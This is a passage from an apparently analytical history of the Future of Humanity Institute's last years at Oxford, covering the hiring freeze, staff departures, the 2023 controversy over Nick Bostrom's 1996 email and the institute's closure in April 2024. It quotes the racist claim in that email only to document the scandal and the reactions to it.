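According to Sandberg, the AI governance programme, now GovAI, left Oxford in 2021 to escape the Faculty administration's restrictions. The timing supports his account, since the team had become FHI's largest and could not grow further inside the institute in the first full year of the freeze. Sandberg adds that it has had great success since.

GovAI might have left eventually anyway. FHI tended to take up neglected topics, show that researchers could make progress on them, and let them go once they could survive elsewhere. AI governance had reached that stage by 2021, and a centre that wanted to advise governments and companies had reasons to prefer a lighter administration than Oxford's. FHI could normally have replaced the people it lost with a new group working on something else, but the freeze prevented this and made the departure a permanent loss for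 the institute, even if it was good for GovAI.

FHI's remaining staff continued to produce research as their numbers fell. In 2021 FHI co-wrote *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks, and Toby Ord advised the office of the United Nations Secretary-General. Robert Long led a new programme on digital minds, studying what sentient AI would mean for ethics and policy. Several junior researchers went on secondment to government.

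### A pandemic grant that Oxford could not take

Jan Kulveit, who worked at FHI from 2018 to 2023, led the Epidemic Forecasting Project, which forecast the spread of COVID-19 during the first wave. Sandberg says the project provided analysis for officials in several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. Kulveit wanted to expand it to produce medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which could have given warning of a second wave.

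A philanthropic funder offered to pay for the expansion, but it never happened. According to Ough, the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have gone towards hiring software engineers from outside. Kulveit told Ough this was frustrating because his team had the best forecasters and some idea of what was coming. He came to worry that universities would also process grants too slowly for some of the other dangers FHI studied.

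It is doubtful that FHI's own freeze was responsible, although people tend to tell this story alongside the freeze. A project meant to warn of the second wave needed its money by the summer of 2020, and FHI's freeze probably began some months later.

Oxford's general freeze is a more likely cause. Under the April 2020 rules, departments needed approval from one of the central panels to appoint any contractor. If Kulveit's engineers were to be contractors, his project would have needed this approval just as the university was trying to cut costs. This is a guess, since Ough doesn't mention the panels. If it is right, the obstacle was an emergency rule for the whole university, and the Faculty had little to do with it.

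Some FHI staff thought the delays of this period led to deaths. That is possible, though it depends on how good the forecasts would have been and whether any government would have acted on them. It is easier to accept Kulveit's narrower complaint that a grant arriving after several months is of little use in an epidemic where cases can double within days.

### The appeal to the vice-chancellor

FHI tried to bypass the Faculty by asking Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to tell the vice-chancellor that FHI should have more autonomy. Ough places this appeal before August 2021 but gives no exact date. Staff told him that Oxford did not take it well.

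FHI's attempt was understandable. The foundation had given the Faculty the largest donation in its history, and much of the money was going unused. A vice-chancellor might be expected to care about this more than a Faculty office did. FHI's staff also had little other leverage, since they needed the Faculty's cooperation for nearly everything.

But the university is very unlikely to have welcomed a funder's request to change how the Faculty was run. Oxford refuses gifts whose conditions would compromise its autonomy, and such a request comes close to being a condition of that kind, even when no gift depends on it. The Faculty would also have learned that FHI had taken their dispute to the head of the university through a third party. If relations were already bad, this probably made it harder to negotiate an end to the freeze.

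The only published account of Oxford's reaction comes from FHI's staff, and nobody has described Richardson's reply. Still, the staff had no obvious reason to invent a story in which their own plan backfired.

### Cotton-Barratt's resignation

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had started the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. He addressed his resignation letter to Bostrom and shared it with FHI's staff and some of its allies. Ough, who later read the letter, describes its tone as gentle and conciliatory.

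Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. He thought Bostrom delegated badly and was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had harmed the institute by putting his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. jtm's phrase about an unreasonably bad relationship with the Faculty almost certainly comes from this letter. jtm doesn't name the author, but the date and the way the letter circulated match.

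The letter is some of the best evidence on the freeze. Cotton-Barratt wrote it more than two and a half years before the closure, when he had no need to explain FHI's end or defend its memory. He was senior enough to know how the institute worked, and he was writing to people who could have contradicted him. But the freeze had stopped recruitment to the programme he had built, so he was not a neutral observer. His criticism of Bostrom also does not establish whether the Faculty had behaved reasonably, since Bostrom could have neglected the relationship while the Faculty was also being obstructive.

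The letter eventually reached the Faculty, to the dismay of FHI's staff. Ough says Cotton-Barratt wasn't responsible for this, but doesn't say who passed it on. Bostrom told him that the letter was well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm". Bostrom thought it came out of effective altruism's culture of extreme openness, and said it "set us back administratively by about a year".

No one else has confirmed this estimate, and such an effect would be hard to measure. It suggests that Bostrom thought FHI was making progress with the Faculty in the summer of 2021, since he believed some had been lost. The letter presumably did damage because one of FHI's own senior researchers was agreeing in writing with the Faculty's long-standing complaints about the institute's management.

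Cotton-Barratt told Ough in 2024 that Bostrom had done a great job building FHI and that the world had lost somewhere special. He said he had written the letter hoping it would help FHI improve.

In early 2022 the Faculty carried out a formal review of FHI. When someone suggested that this was part of a routine review of every department, jtm disagreed, citing conversations among staff and an email the Faculty had sent them. After the closure, another person wrote online that they had been consulted for a review of FHI's position within Oxford and its options. That consultation took place before the 2023 controversy, so it was probably part of the same review. jtm never heard the outcome. If the Faculty was considering FHI's future at that point, it was doing so months before Bostrom's old email resurfaced in January 2023.

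### Trajan House

FHI gave up Littlegate House during the pandemic and in 2021 moved to Trajan House, an office building on the outskirts of Oxford. The building overlooked a graveyard, and Bostrom called it "Corpsewatch Manor". The Centre for Effective Altruism and several like-minded non-profits also had offices there.

The new rooms were not much bigger than the old ones, and boxes sat unopened in them for months. There was a nap room, but university employees were not allowed to use it. Staff no longer had the whiteboard-lined room where they used to work out ideas together, and senior researchers came in less often.

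The move made intellectual sense because FHI's new neighbours cared about the same problems and many had adopted ideas that began at the institute. Ough thinks the move may not have helped relations with the university. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told him that Oxford and the Faculty had rarely shown much interest or pride in effective altruism. The former employee suspected personal grudges.

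However, the address can't have mattered much if the Global Priorities Institute was hiring from the same offices, as jtm says. The move may have done more harm by taking FHI away from its natural ally, the Uehiro Centre, which Sandberg says it had remained close to until then. FHI now had less everyday contact with sympathetic philosophers when it badly needed it.

### Singh's departure

The freeze made it especially risky for FHI to depend on a few administrators. When its operations team broke up in 2017, FHI rebuilt it within about a year. By 2022 FHI could not count on replacing anyone who left, including the people negotiating exceptions to the freeze.

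Singh left in June 2022, after five years and several senior operations jobs. The $400,000 for administration had come only seven months earlier, so a lack of money for her work was probably not the problem. She described FHI's decline to Ough as "death by a thousand paper cuts". Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, said it felt as if the institute was dying slowly. By the autumn, seminars and social gatherings were becoming rarer.

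After Singh left, the Faculty seconded a part-time administrator to FHI, who covered a fraction of her hours.

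## Bostrom's 1996 email and the investigation of 2023

FHI had been losing staff for about two years when an email Bostrom had written as a student became news in January 2023. The university suspended him, and the institute spent much of that year without its director.

### The mailing list

In 1996 Bostrom, a 23-year-old student in London, posted on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group who hoped to use technology to live longer and overcome the limits of human biology. That August another member, Musick (1996), argued in *Offending People's Minds* that it is sometimes good to state an idea bluntly, even if listeners take offence. He didn't mean insulting people or ridiculing their beliefs.

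In his answer, *Re: Offending People's Minds*, Bostrom (1996) wrote that the more repugnant a statement sounded, the more it appealed to him, provided it was logically correct. His example was the claim that Black people are "more stupid" than white people. He wrote that he liked this sentence and thought it was true, but that he did not dislike Black people or think it fair to treat them badly. From what he had read, he thought it probable that their average IQ was lower than that of humanity in general, though he said he might be wrong about the facts. He thought most people would hear the sentence as an expression of hatred, which he spelled out using a racial slur. He concluded that this way of speaking would be well received on the list but might be less effective with other people, and could do the speaker "some personal damage".

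Other members objected almost at once. Sarah Marr (1996) replied that "stupid" is a highly emotive word and that it was naive to expect anyone to take it objectively. Fred Moulton (1996) thought the sentence was at best a confusing example of a truth, and suggested that people looking for offensive truths might choose some about themselves.

By his own account, Bostrom apologised within 24 hours, but he kept defending his choice of words for about a week. In a message that Marr quoted on 25 August, he suggested that "stupid" might lose its sting if people used it as though it had none. The next day he wrote that he would hate to give up "the most expressive part of my language". On 30 August he was still explaining the sentence, and asked whether a reader had taken it to be about all Black people. Eric Watt Forste (1996) quoted this message and warned him that anyone who insists on speaking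 in easily misunderstood ways will get into trouble.

These messages are compatible with an early apology if Bostrom was sorry about the slur but still stood by the rest.

### Discovery and publication

Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist turned prominent critic of the movement, came across the email in 2022. Ough writes that this was seventeen years after Bostrom sent it, which must be a slip, since the gap was about twenty-six.

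Torres described the discovery in the Truthdig article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. Torres wrote to everyone who had taken part in the thread to ask whether the email was genuine, and one of them confirmed that it was. Torres also asked Anders Sandberg, an old acquaintance from conferences on existential risk, who replied that it was probably authentic and then apparently alerted Bostrom.

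Bostrom published the email himself. In *Apology for an Old Email*, dated 9 January 2023, he wrote that he had heard somebody was digging through the list's archives for embarrassing material. He feared that people would use selected pieces in "smear campaigns" and wanted to pre-empt them.

Bostrom does not use Twitter, so Sandberg posted the document there for him. Ough also dates Sandberg's post to 9 January, but a critic who wrote about the apology soon afterwards dated it to 11 January. The later date fits the reactions better, because the first statements from organisations came on the 12th and 13th.

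Torres had planned to mention the email only as background in an article about longtermism and eugenics. Truthdig published the finished article on 23 January, two weeks after the apology. In it, Torres suggested that Bostrom's apology had drawn more public attention to longtermism than anything Torres might have written about the email. No one can know how much attention the original article would have received, but Bostrom's attempt to limit the damage clearly didn't work.

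### What Bostrom apologised for

Bostrom completely repudiated the email, called the slur repulsive and apologised "unreservedly". He wrote that the email did not accurately represent his views, "then or now". This is hard to reconcile with the original, in which he said he thought the sentence was true. Perhaps he meant that the email gave a false impression of his attitude to Black people, but he didn't explain.

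He then said he thought it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrients and basic health care leads to unequal outcomes in society, sometimes including differences in cognitive capacity. He said he had given many thousands of pounds to charities working on this problem, including GiveDirectly and the Black Health Alliance.

Bostrom declined to judge whether genes also contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups. He wrote that it was not his area of expertise, that he had no particular interest in the question, and that he would leave the debate to people with more relevant knowledge.

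Bostrom then wrote a long paragraph on eugenics, although the 1996 email had not mentioned the subject. He said he did not support eugenics as the word is commonly understood, but he favoured giving parents wide choice over genetic screening and similar techniques, including some uses that might count as enhancing a child rather than preventing disease. He had published on these questions for years and may have expected critics to raise them. Torres and others accused longtermists of promoting eugenics, a charge that went well beyond the email.

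### Critics and defenders

Much of the criticism concerned what Bostrom had left out of his apology. The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing ‘Disgusting’ N-Word Mass Email* noted that he had not explicitly apologised for his claims about IQ. Torres found it hard not to conclude that he still believed them. Linsey McGoey argued in Jacobin that the main problem was the worldview behind the email, not its style. The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* later quoted her with approval.

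Critics also disliked the tone. Torres thinks a good apology should show that the person understands the harm, feels real remorse and is taking steps to put things right. Torres found almost no sign that Bostrom understood why his claim was hurtful or wrong. The statement contained typing errors and repeated the slur in full. It also opened with Bostrom's fear of being smeared, which made him sound like the victim.

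Sandberg's post made matters worse for some readers. He wrote that the email did not represent the views or behaviour he had seen from Bostrom over 25 years. This was relevant testimony from a close colleague, though Sandberg was also a friend. But he added that the email had become significantly more offensive because cultural attitudes had changed. Several people replied that it would have been just as offensive in the mid-1990s. The 1996 replies partly support them, since some members of the list had objected even though blunt speech was prized there, but Marr's complaint was mainly about the choice of words.

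Bostrom also had many defenders, especially among effective altruists. The EA Forum, the movement's main online forum, gathered the arguments on a topic page, *Bostrom apology*, where one thread has more than 200 comments. Some defenders thought people were judging a distinguished philosopher by one message he had written as a student and had long since disowned. Others said that quoting the slur in 2023 to condemn it, as he had done, was different from using it. Critics replied that he could easily have blanked it out, as newspapers did.

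Bostrom's defenders mainly appealed to his honesty. A Nigerian member living in Britain wrote that the affair had slightly raised their opinion of Bostrom, because he had not professed a more acceptable view than the one he held. On this account, a movement will do less good in the long run if its leading thinkers say what is expected of them. Another member objected that such discussions hurt Black people in the movement, probably encourage racism and make the movement's charitable work harder, and that Bostrom's personal sense of integrity did not justify this harm.

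Both sides cited the geneticist Adam Rutherford, who has written that nobody can fully rule out genetic causes for differences in average test scores between populations, but that such causes seem unlikely. Bostrom could have reported this view without claiming any expertise. His defenders were right that he should not have professed a belief he didn't hold. But he didn't say what specialists think, so readers had to guess whether he agreed with them, and many understandably assumed the worst.

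### A condemnation and a correction

Effective altruists were already dealing with another scandal. In the autumn of 2022, the businesses of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had promised the movement enormous sums, had collapsed amid fraud. Ough writes that this damaged FHI's reputation too. The movement's organisations therefore had good reason to respond quickly to the email.

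The Centre for Effective Altruism, which shared Trajan House with FHI, condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words" in a statement on 12 January and said that effective altruism rests on the belief that all people count equally.

Oliver Habryka, a well-known member of the movement, replied the next morning that the Centre was speaking for people who did not agree with it. He denied that the equal worth of all people was a core belief of effective altruism, and pointed out that its members often discuss whether some minds can suffer more than others. Several people answered that he had misread the familiar principle that one person's wellbeing matters as much as another's. Habryka also complained, with more justification, that the Centre had not made clear whether it was condemning the email or the apology, and had linked to neither.

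On 20 January, the Centre's head of communications, Hashim, clarified in *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email* (2023) that the Centre had been condemning the 1996 email. He said the Centre had drafted the text as a short quotation for journalists and should not have posted it on the forum. He also apologised for the line about equality, since readers might take it to mean that Bostrom disagreed with it. Hashim did not withdraw the condemnation, and he was still glad that the Centre had said something.

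### Oxford's first response

The university told The Daily Beast that it and the Faculty were investigating, and in the same statement condemned Bostrom's views "in the strongest terms possible". Nobody disputed that he had written the email, so Oxford could condemn its content immediately and still investigate what he now believed and whether he should face any penalty.

Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email* reported the Faculty's own statement, published on 13 January. The Faculty said it was committed to free speech and did not moderate its members' opinions, but that there was no room for hate speech. The Faculty Board referred to views that had come to light in the email "and their recent apology", and rejected both the views and the language. The board evidently objected to something in the apology too, but did not specify what.

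The chair of the board sent the same statement to all philosophy students, along with details of where to find support. Two Black students told Cherwell how the email had affected them. Joyce Ekakoro said it had tainted her time at Oxford. Deborah Ogunnoiki, who studied classics and philosophy, said it terrified her that someone who might have taught her could casually suggest that her race made her less intelligent. She felt the philosophy department was protecting Bostrom more than its Black students. The Faculty was therefore under pressure to show that it took the matter seriously, regardless of its view of FHI's administration.

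### A call for Bostrom to step down

During the investigation, an anonymous effective altruist argued online that Bostrom should resign as FHI's director but stay on as a senior researcher and keep his professorship. The author praised Bostrom's intellectual work. The post was mostly about management, and the author cited the apology as further evidence that Bostrom was unsuited to running an institute.

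According to the author, the apology was glib, seemed open to discredited theories about race and included an irrelevant digression on eugenics. Bostrom appeared not to have shown it to anyone beforehand, since a colleague or a communications professional would presumably have spotted the problems. The author thought the apology had damaged FHI's relations with the university, funders, partner organisations and its own staff. Jonas Sandbrink, whom the author described as the last full-time researcher in FHI's biosecurity group, had recently resigned, citing the director's "upsetting behaviour and careless attitude" on matters of social justice and basic decency.

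The author also claimed that Bostrom had gone through five to ten administrators in a decade because he micromanaged them. The number is plausible, since five operations staff had moved on within a few months in 2017. The explanation is less certain, because two jobs on contracts of two or three years would go through six to ten people in a decade even if nobody left early. Owen Cotton-Barratt had also criticised Bostrom's management, but he complained that Bostrom delegated badly and communicated too little.

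The same author wrote that the freeze was supposed to last until FHI had sorted out its administrative problems, and predicted that it would continue if Bostrom stayed. The freeze did continue, but this doesn't show that the Faculty would have lifted it for someone else.

Nobody has publicly identified the author, who gave no affiliation and claimed to be posting anonymously to avoid "interpersonal drama" rather than harm to their career. The post reads as though the author knew FHI well or had talked to people who did. But the author gave no source for the claims about administrators or the freeze, so those claims carry less weight than Cotton-Barratt's signed letter.

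Some former staff agreed with the post under their own names. One who had worked at FHI for two years wrote that Bostrom's departure as director was overdue and that they knew nobody who valued him as a manager. But a research scholar from 2018 to 2020 had never heard anyone at FHI say Bostrom should resign, and doubted that the institute could function without him.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh took no position on whether Bostrom should go. He had been unhappy with the apology, but he said he had never heard racist views at FHI and would have left if he had. He suggested a second director with real authority to run the institute, which was close to the role he had once played.

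Habryka did not want Bostrom to resign. He valued FHI for its research more than for how smoothly it ran, and could think of nobody else who could have assembled the same group of people. Another person had favoured a change of director some months earlier but now thought Bostrom should stay for a while, so that nobody would conclude he had given in to bullying. Someone else had heard that, before the apology, Bostrom might have considered stepping down, and that he was now less likely to. If that is right, the controversy made it harder to try the one change that several people close to FHI thought might save it.

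### Suspension and the August finding

Ough writes that the university suspended Bostrom while it and the Faculty investigated him. During the suspension he could not contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. A former staff member told Ough that Bostrom is "an extreme stickler for rules", which suggests he obeyed the ban.

Bostrom's staff told Ough that the university refused to discuss the institute's future with them because this was a matter for the director, whom it had barred from speaking to them. Ough does not mention an acting director. If the staff's account is right, FHI had no one who could negotiate for it while the freeze continued and contracts ran out.

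On 10 August 2023, the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist or believe that he held racist views, and that it considered his January apology sincere. He then went back to work.

The public wording of this finding comes from Bostrom, who added an excerpt from Oxford's letter to the apology on his website. Ough quotes part of the same passage but does not say how he obtained it, so his book can't count as independent confirmation. Bostrom probably did not invent the letter, since Oxford could easily have disowned it. But he chose the excerpt, which contains an ellipsis, so the full letter may also have included criticism.

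In the excerpt, university officials praise Bostrom for acknowledging the distress he had caused. He had not mentioned anyone's distress in the January apology, so he presumably said more to the investigators than he had in public. They may therefore have had better grounds than his critics for judging him sincere. Their finding was about his beliefs and remorse, and they could have reached it while thinking he ran FHI badly.

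### The email and the dates

The email almost certainly did not cause the freeze. Torres found it in 2022, when FHI had already been unable to hire freely for at least a year. Someone at Oxford could have read it earlier, since it had been in an online archive for much longer, but there is no sign that anyone did. By January 2023 the governance team had left, as had Cotton-Barratt and Tanya Singh, and the Faculty had reviewed the institute.

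In late 2023, only months after the investigation ended, the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Some members of the Faculty may have been less willing to keep Bostrom's institute after the scandal, even though the university had cleared him of being a racist. Bostrom says Oxford told him that the email played no part in the decision. Even if that is true, his suspension could have contributed to the outcome, because for several months he could not negotiate with the Faculty or look for another home for FHI.

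## Rescue plans, the end of contracts and the closure, 2021–2024

Throughout FHI's last years, its senior staff looked for ways to save it. According to Ough, they discussed handing its management to a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges, and leaving the university altogether. They also held talks with Oxford's Faculty of Physics about a transfer. None of these plans succeeded. Ough doesn't date them or say who proposed or rejected them, so the reasons they failed have to be inferred mostly from how Oxford works.

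A chief executive would have helped if FHI's main problem was Bostrom's management, and a new institutional home would have helped if it was the Faculty. FHI's staff apparently never settled on one diagnosis, and both may have been partly right.

### A chief executive

Under this plan, Bostrom would have continued to direct the research while someone else ran the institute. This would have addressed most of the complaints in Owen Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter, and it resembled the arrangement of the early 2010s, when Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh managed relations with the Faculty. It was also the least disruptive plan, since FHI would have kept its money, its offices and its place in Oxford.

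The freeze made this plan hard to carry out. An outside candidate would have needed a new post, which the Faculty had to request, and Oxford's salary rules would have limited the pay. FHI could have promoted someone instead, but Cotton-Barratt and Tanya Singh had both left by summer 2022, and few others had as much experience running large parts of the institute.

A chief executive would also have had little formal power, because the Faculty and the Humanities Division would still have decided on every post. A new manager could mainly have offered time and patience. That had worked for Ó hÉigeartaigh, but when he started, the institute was much smaller and there was no freeze. Ough doesn't say whether Bostrom was willing to give up managing the institute, or whether anyone put the idea to the Faculty.

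### A college

Oxford's colleges govern themselves and have their own money and employees. In principle, a college could have hired FHI's researchers without asking the Faculty for posts, and the institute would still have been part of Oxford.

But the college would have taken on the work that the Faculty found burdensome. Most colleges have small offices that mainly look after students, and a research group with constant turnover would have been an odd addition. The university would also have had to agree to move money that donors had given it for FHI. Ough names no college and writes only that staff "mooted" the idea, so they may only have talked about it.

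### The Faculty of Physics

The physics plan went further, reaching talks between the two sides. It would have moved FHI from the Humanities Division to the Mathematical, Physical and Life Sciences Division, which had been lenient with externally funded posts during Oxford's general recruitment freeze. Physics departments also tend to employ many researchers on short grants, so their administrators would have found FHI's turnover much less strange than the philosophy faculty's administrators did.

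FHI had some intellectual fit with physics. Bostrom had studied the subject, and Sandberg was working on the physical limits of what any future civilisation could achieve. But physicists would have struggled to judge FHI's work on ethics or government policy.

Ough reports that FHI's staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the transfer, but he cites no document and doesn't say what the Faculty supposedly did.

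The Faculty did have the opportunity to block a transfer. It held FHI's money in its accounts and administered its staff, so a transfer could hardly have gone ahead without its cooperation, and delay alone might have stopped it. Physics would probably have asked the philosophers what FHI was like to work with. An honest answer about skipped risk assessments and disputes over procedure could have ended the talks, and FHI's staff might well have seen that as sabotage.

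The Faculty's motive is harder to find. If FHI was a burden on the Faculty's office, the Faculty had good reason to let another department take it. Some philosophers may have wanted the institute to close rather than move, or may not have wanted to pass a problem on to their colleagues, but nobody has produced evidence of either.

The physics department may also have lost interest for its own reasons, especially if the talks were still under way in January 2023, when Bostrom's old email became news. The staff who suspected the Faculty knew more about the talks than anyone who has written about them, so their suspicion deserves some weight, but it isn't enough to conclude that the Faculty blocked the move.

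### Leaving Oxford

FHI's staff could have left the university without the Faculty's agreement, as the governance team did in 2021. An independent non-profit could have hired whomever it liked and paid them whatever its funders would support.

A charity already existed partly to support FHI's work, according to the Charity Commission's *Future of Humanity Foundation* entry. Open Charities' *Future Of Humanity Foundation* page dates its registration to 23 November 2020, close to the start of the freeze. In the year to March 2022, the charity took in £270,351, enough to employ a few researchers, and spent £72,821.

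The foundation may not have been intended as an escape route, despite its date. Its founders must have started the paperwork before it was registered, possibly before they knew about the freeze. None of the former staff who have described the rescue plans mention the foundation, and jtm, the researcher who joined in October 2021, never heard anything about it at FHI.

Ough writes that staff were reluctant to leave because they valued their association with Oxford. FHI studied subjects that many academics had once found ridiculous, and the university's name presumably made it easier for officials and other scholars to take its work seriously. Bostrom had made a similar point in a 2018 poem, which Sandberg reprinted, writing that Oxford's "magisterial inefficiency" left hiding places where unusual work could grow, and that FHI's odd habits were "shielded from ridicule" there.

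Staff who left would also have needed either Oxford's consent to take FHI's money with them or fresh grants.

Bostrom told Ough in 2024 that he wished he had ended FHI himself in 2019 or 2020. At that point the institute had around 40 staff and a funder willing to pay for more, so a successor outside Oxford could have started with much of the group. By 2023 most of those people had found other jobs.

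He was speaking with hindsight, though, and may have meant closing FHI rather than moving it. FHI was larger in 2019 than it had ever been, and few directors would have given up an Oxford institute then because of trouble with paperwork.

### The decision not to renew

The Faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. This was enough to end the institute, even without a formal vote to abolish it. FHI had no legal existence apart from the university. Nearly everyone there worked on a fixed-term contract, and the freeze prevented FHI from replacing anyone who left, so it would have had no employees once the last contract expired.

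FHI's short contracts had made it easy for the institute to let people go, and they also allowed the Faculty to close it in this way. To close a department of permanent academics, the Faculty would have had to make them redundant or wait for them to retire.

Neither FHI nor Oxford has published the number of people affected. jtm described FHI in early 2023 as a place where "about a handful" of researchers were working with great freedom but little organisation around them. Jan Kulveit, who had led the pandemic forecasting project, left that year. Ough reports that Toby Ord, Eric Drexler and Sandberg stayed until the end. Bostrom and Lewis Hammond, who was still working there in March 2024, bring the number to five. A reasonable guess is that five to ten people remained.

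The speed of the closure is a little puzzling. Contracts of two or three years normally end at different times, so if the Faculty had simply let them run out, some would probably have lasted into 2025. Bostrom told Ough he had imagined a gradual end like this, in which the Faculty would "let us bleed out".

Instead, FHI closed on a single day, within about six months of the decision. The remaining contracts may all have been close to expiring, perhaps because the Faculty had been granting only brief extensions. Or the university may have chosen a closing date and made separate arrangements for anyone whose contract ran past it. Ough's description of the university as "finally swinging the axe" fits the second explanation better.

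### The last weeks

Hammond said that FHI's staff had been "in this weird limbo for ages". They had lost the ability to update their website in 2022, so for almost two years it still described FHI as a world-leading research centre while most of them left.

In March 2024, a university IT worker interrupted Hammond at his desk in Trajan House to tell him that FHI was closing and that he would have to return his computer. Hammond wasn't surprised to get the news this way, which he thought typical of how people were communicating by then.

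According to Sandberg, the Faculty had announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the contracts. Staff therefore had some warning of the closure, and the story doesn't show that the Faculty had kept it secret. Hammond may have known about the closure but not its date, or the announcement may not have reached him. In either case, someone had arranged to collect the equipment before making sure that the people using it knew why.

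The Oxford Times reported that the institute's final report came out on 12 April, four days before FHI closed. The report gives the closing date, so Sandberg and his colleagues evidently learned it before the closure.

Hammond and his colleagues left the office, and university staff told the other organisations in Trajan House not to use the empty room. Bostrom was working on a book in a chalet in the Alps. He told Ough that the end came as a relief, and he went back to work after hearing the news.

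FHI formally closed on 16 April 2024. Ord invited the remaining staff and some friends of the institute to the Holly Bush, a pub in Oxford, for what they now call FHI's wake. In his eulogy he called its closure "overdetermined", meaning that fewer causes would have been enough. He also pointed out that FHI had far outlasted its original three years of funding. He said that perhaps nothing would replace it, and that perhaps that was okay. After the wake he put the closing statement on FHI's website.

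Several of the staff ended up outside the university after all. By 2025, Ord and his former research assistant, Fin Moorhouse, were working at Forethought, a non-profit based in Oxford but independent of the university. Sandberg joined a new research centre in Stockholm. A commenter in the online thread *FHI has shut down yesterday* noticed that Bostrom's website now listed him as principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which didn't seem to have a website yet.

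### The money left over

FHI still had unspent money when the freeze began, and possibly when the institute closed. Part of the 2018 award may never have reached Oxford. Open Philanthropy describes $12,250,810 as the amount "committed to date", with the remaining £4m or so conditional on successful hiring. It also notes that the totals might change, so it could have committed more later, but if it didn't, closing FHI had no effect on that £4m.

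What happened to any money Oxford had already received is less clear. FHI had three more years of salaries to pay after the freeze began, so the balance in April 2024 may have been much smaller than in 2020. The university could presumably have returned what was left or asked the foundation for permission to spend it on similar research elsewhere in Oxford. Neither has published what it did. Since the Faculty could not have kept restricted gifts as general income, there is no good reason to think that it closed FHI to keep the money.

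### Two short statements

Oxford told Daily Nous, a news site for academic philosophers, that it had taken the "difficult decision" to close FHI. It thanked the research team for an important contribution to the study of the future of humanity, and added that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue to work on the subject. *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, in the student newspaper Cherwell, quotes almost the same statement from a spokesperson, without the sentence about other researchers.

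The university sent the Oxford Times a different statement in April 2024. In it, a spokesperson said that Oxford regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after such consideration. The spokesperson also praised FHI's contribution and expected other Oxford researchers to continue its work. When Ough later sent the university detailed questions, it replied with the same statement.

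Oxford gave no actual reason for the closure in either version. It didn't say whether it considered FHI too expensive, too badly run or too far from the Faculty's subject, or had some other reason. It also didn't mention the decision on contracts or the freeze, which had kept FHI from hiring freely for more than three years, and didn't explain what part the Faculty had played.

Oxford's reference to regular reviews makes the closure sound routine. The university may have meant the formal review of early 2022, but according to jtm, that review covered only FHI. Oxford has not published the review's findings.

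Oxford's silence is partly understandable, since employers rarely discuss their staff in public and the university had recently investigated the institute's director. But Oxford could have named the body that made the decision, or explained in general terms what was wrong with FHI's place in the Faculty, without breaching confidentiality.

### "Operational bandwidth"

Bostrom says the university did give him a reason. According to Ough, it told him that it lacked the "operational bandwidth", or administrative capacity, to manage FHI. Nobody has published a letter or email containing this explanation, so it rests on Bostrom's word.

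The explanation would have been most plausible in 2019, when FHI had 40 people and its hiring created a lot of work. By late 2023 FHI had perhaps five to ten people and was hiring nobody, so its total workload should have been far smaller.

Two things make the claim more plausible. FHI no longer had its own operations staff, so the Faculty's office had to do work that FHI had once done itself. For example, the Faculty handled jtm's reduction in hours and later resignation. And if the university had wanted a functioning institute rather than a few isolated researchers, it would eventually have had to end the freeze, which would have brought back the hiring work.

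But the freeze had helped create the shortage, since FHI had a grant for administration and could not freely hire administrators. If capacity had been the only obstacle, the obvious solution was to let FHI pay for more of it, though donations can't easily increase the time that senior academics and officials have to supervise an institute. The Faculty also had room for a new AI lab, which Oxford announced within four months of closing FHI. It therefore seems more likely that the university was unwilling to put more effort into FHI than that it was unable to.

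### The denial about the email

Bostrom also asked whether the 1996 email had anything to do with the decision, and he says the university told him it had not. Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted Bostrom's account of either answer. This supports his account only a little. The university had the chance to correct him, but it didn't respond to the substance of any of Ough's questions.

The university would probably have denied a connection whether or not there was one, because it had cleared Bostrom of holding racist views in August 2023. Admitting a few months later that it was closing his institute over the same email would have looked like punishing him and his colleagues for something it had already settled.

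The state of relations before the scandal better supports the denial. In the online thread about the closure, the person consulted for the earlier review wrote that relations were "already highly dysfunctional" by then. The scandal could still have mattered, since officials could answer Bostrom's question honestly without knowing how much the scandal had influenced each of them.

Members of the Faculty have added very little in public since. One academic with links to it, whom Ough doesn't name, was unsure whether to be amused or terrified that "this research SAS team was killed by paperwork", a reference to the British special forces unit. The remark shows that FHI had at least one admirer close to the Faculty, but not how Faculty members saw the decision.

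Oxford is subject to freedom of information law, so someone could request the 2022 review or the minutes of the meetings where the Faculty discussed FHI's contracts, though the university might withhold parts to protect personal information. No response to such a request appears to have been published.

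## What the institute's final report says about its end

Anders Sandberg finished his history of FHI while he still worked there. Ough (2025) calls it the institute's official retrospective in *The Misfit Prodigy*, his book's chapter on FHI. Sandberg's history is the fullest account anyone from FHI has published, and Oxford has published nothing comparable.

Sandberg describes the final report as an epitaph and as an oral history "from some of its members". Former colleagues gave him input, but he writes that the perspective is his own and that others would have emphasised different things.

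Oxford's research archive has a copy of the report, deposited on 12 April 2024. The entry lists Sandberg's department as the Philosophy Faculty and the review status as "Reviewed (other)", without naming a reviewer. University archives routinely accept work by their own staff, so the entry doesn't show that the Faculty endorsed the report. Sandberg was still a university employee at the time, which may have made him more careful, though he still criticised the Faculty.

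### A few hundred words in 92 pages

In most of the final report, Sandberg celebrates FHI's work. He gives about 35 of its 92 pages to the institute's research and the concepts that came out of it, and another 25 to an appendix of photographs. His account of the decline and closure takes up about 200 words, a third of them on the 308 emails, and his discussion of FHI's own failures takes up about 180. He also makes a few passing remarks about the Faculty elsewhere, for example when he explains why GovAI left.

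The final report has only a few sentences on why FHI closed, and they suggest different causes. Such brief coverage is reasonable in a report that commemorates the institute.

### Suffocation

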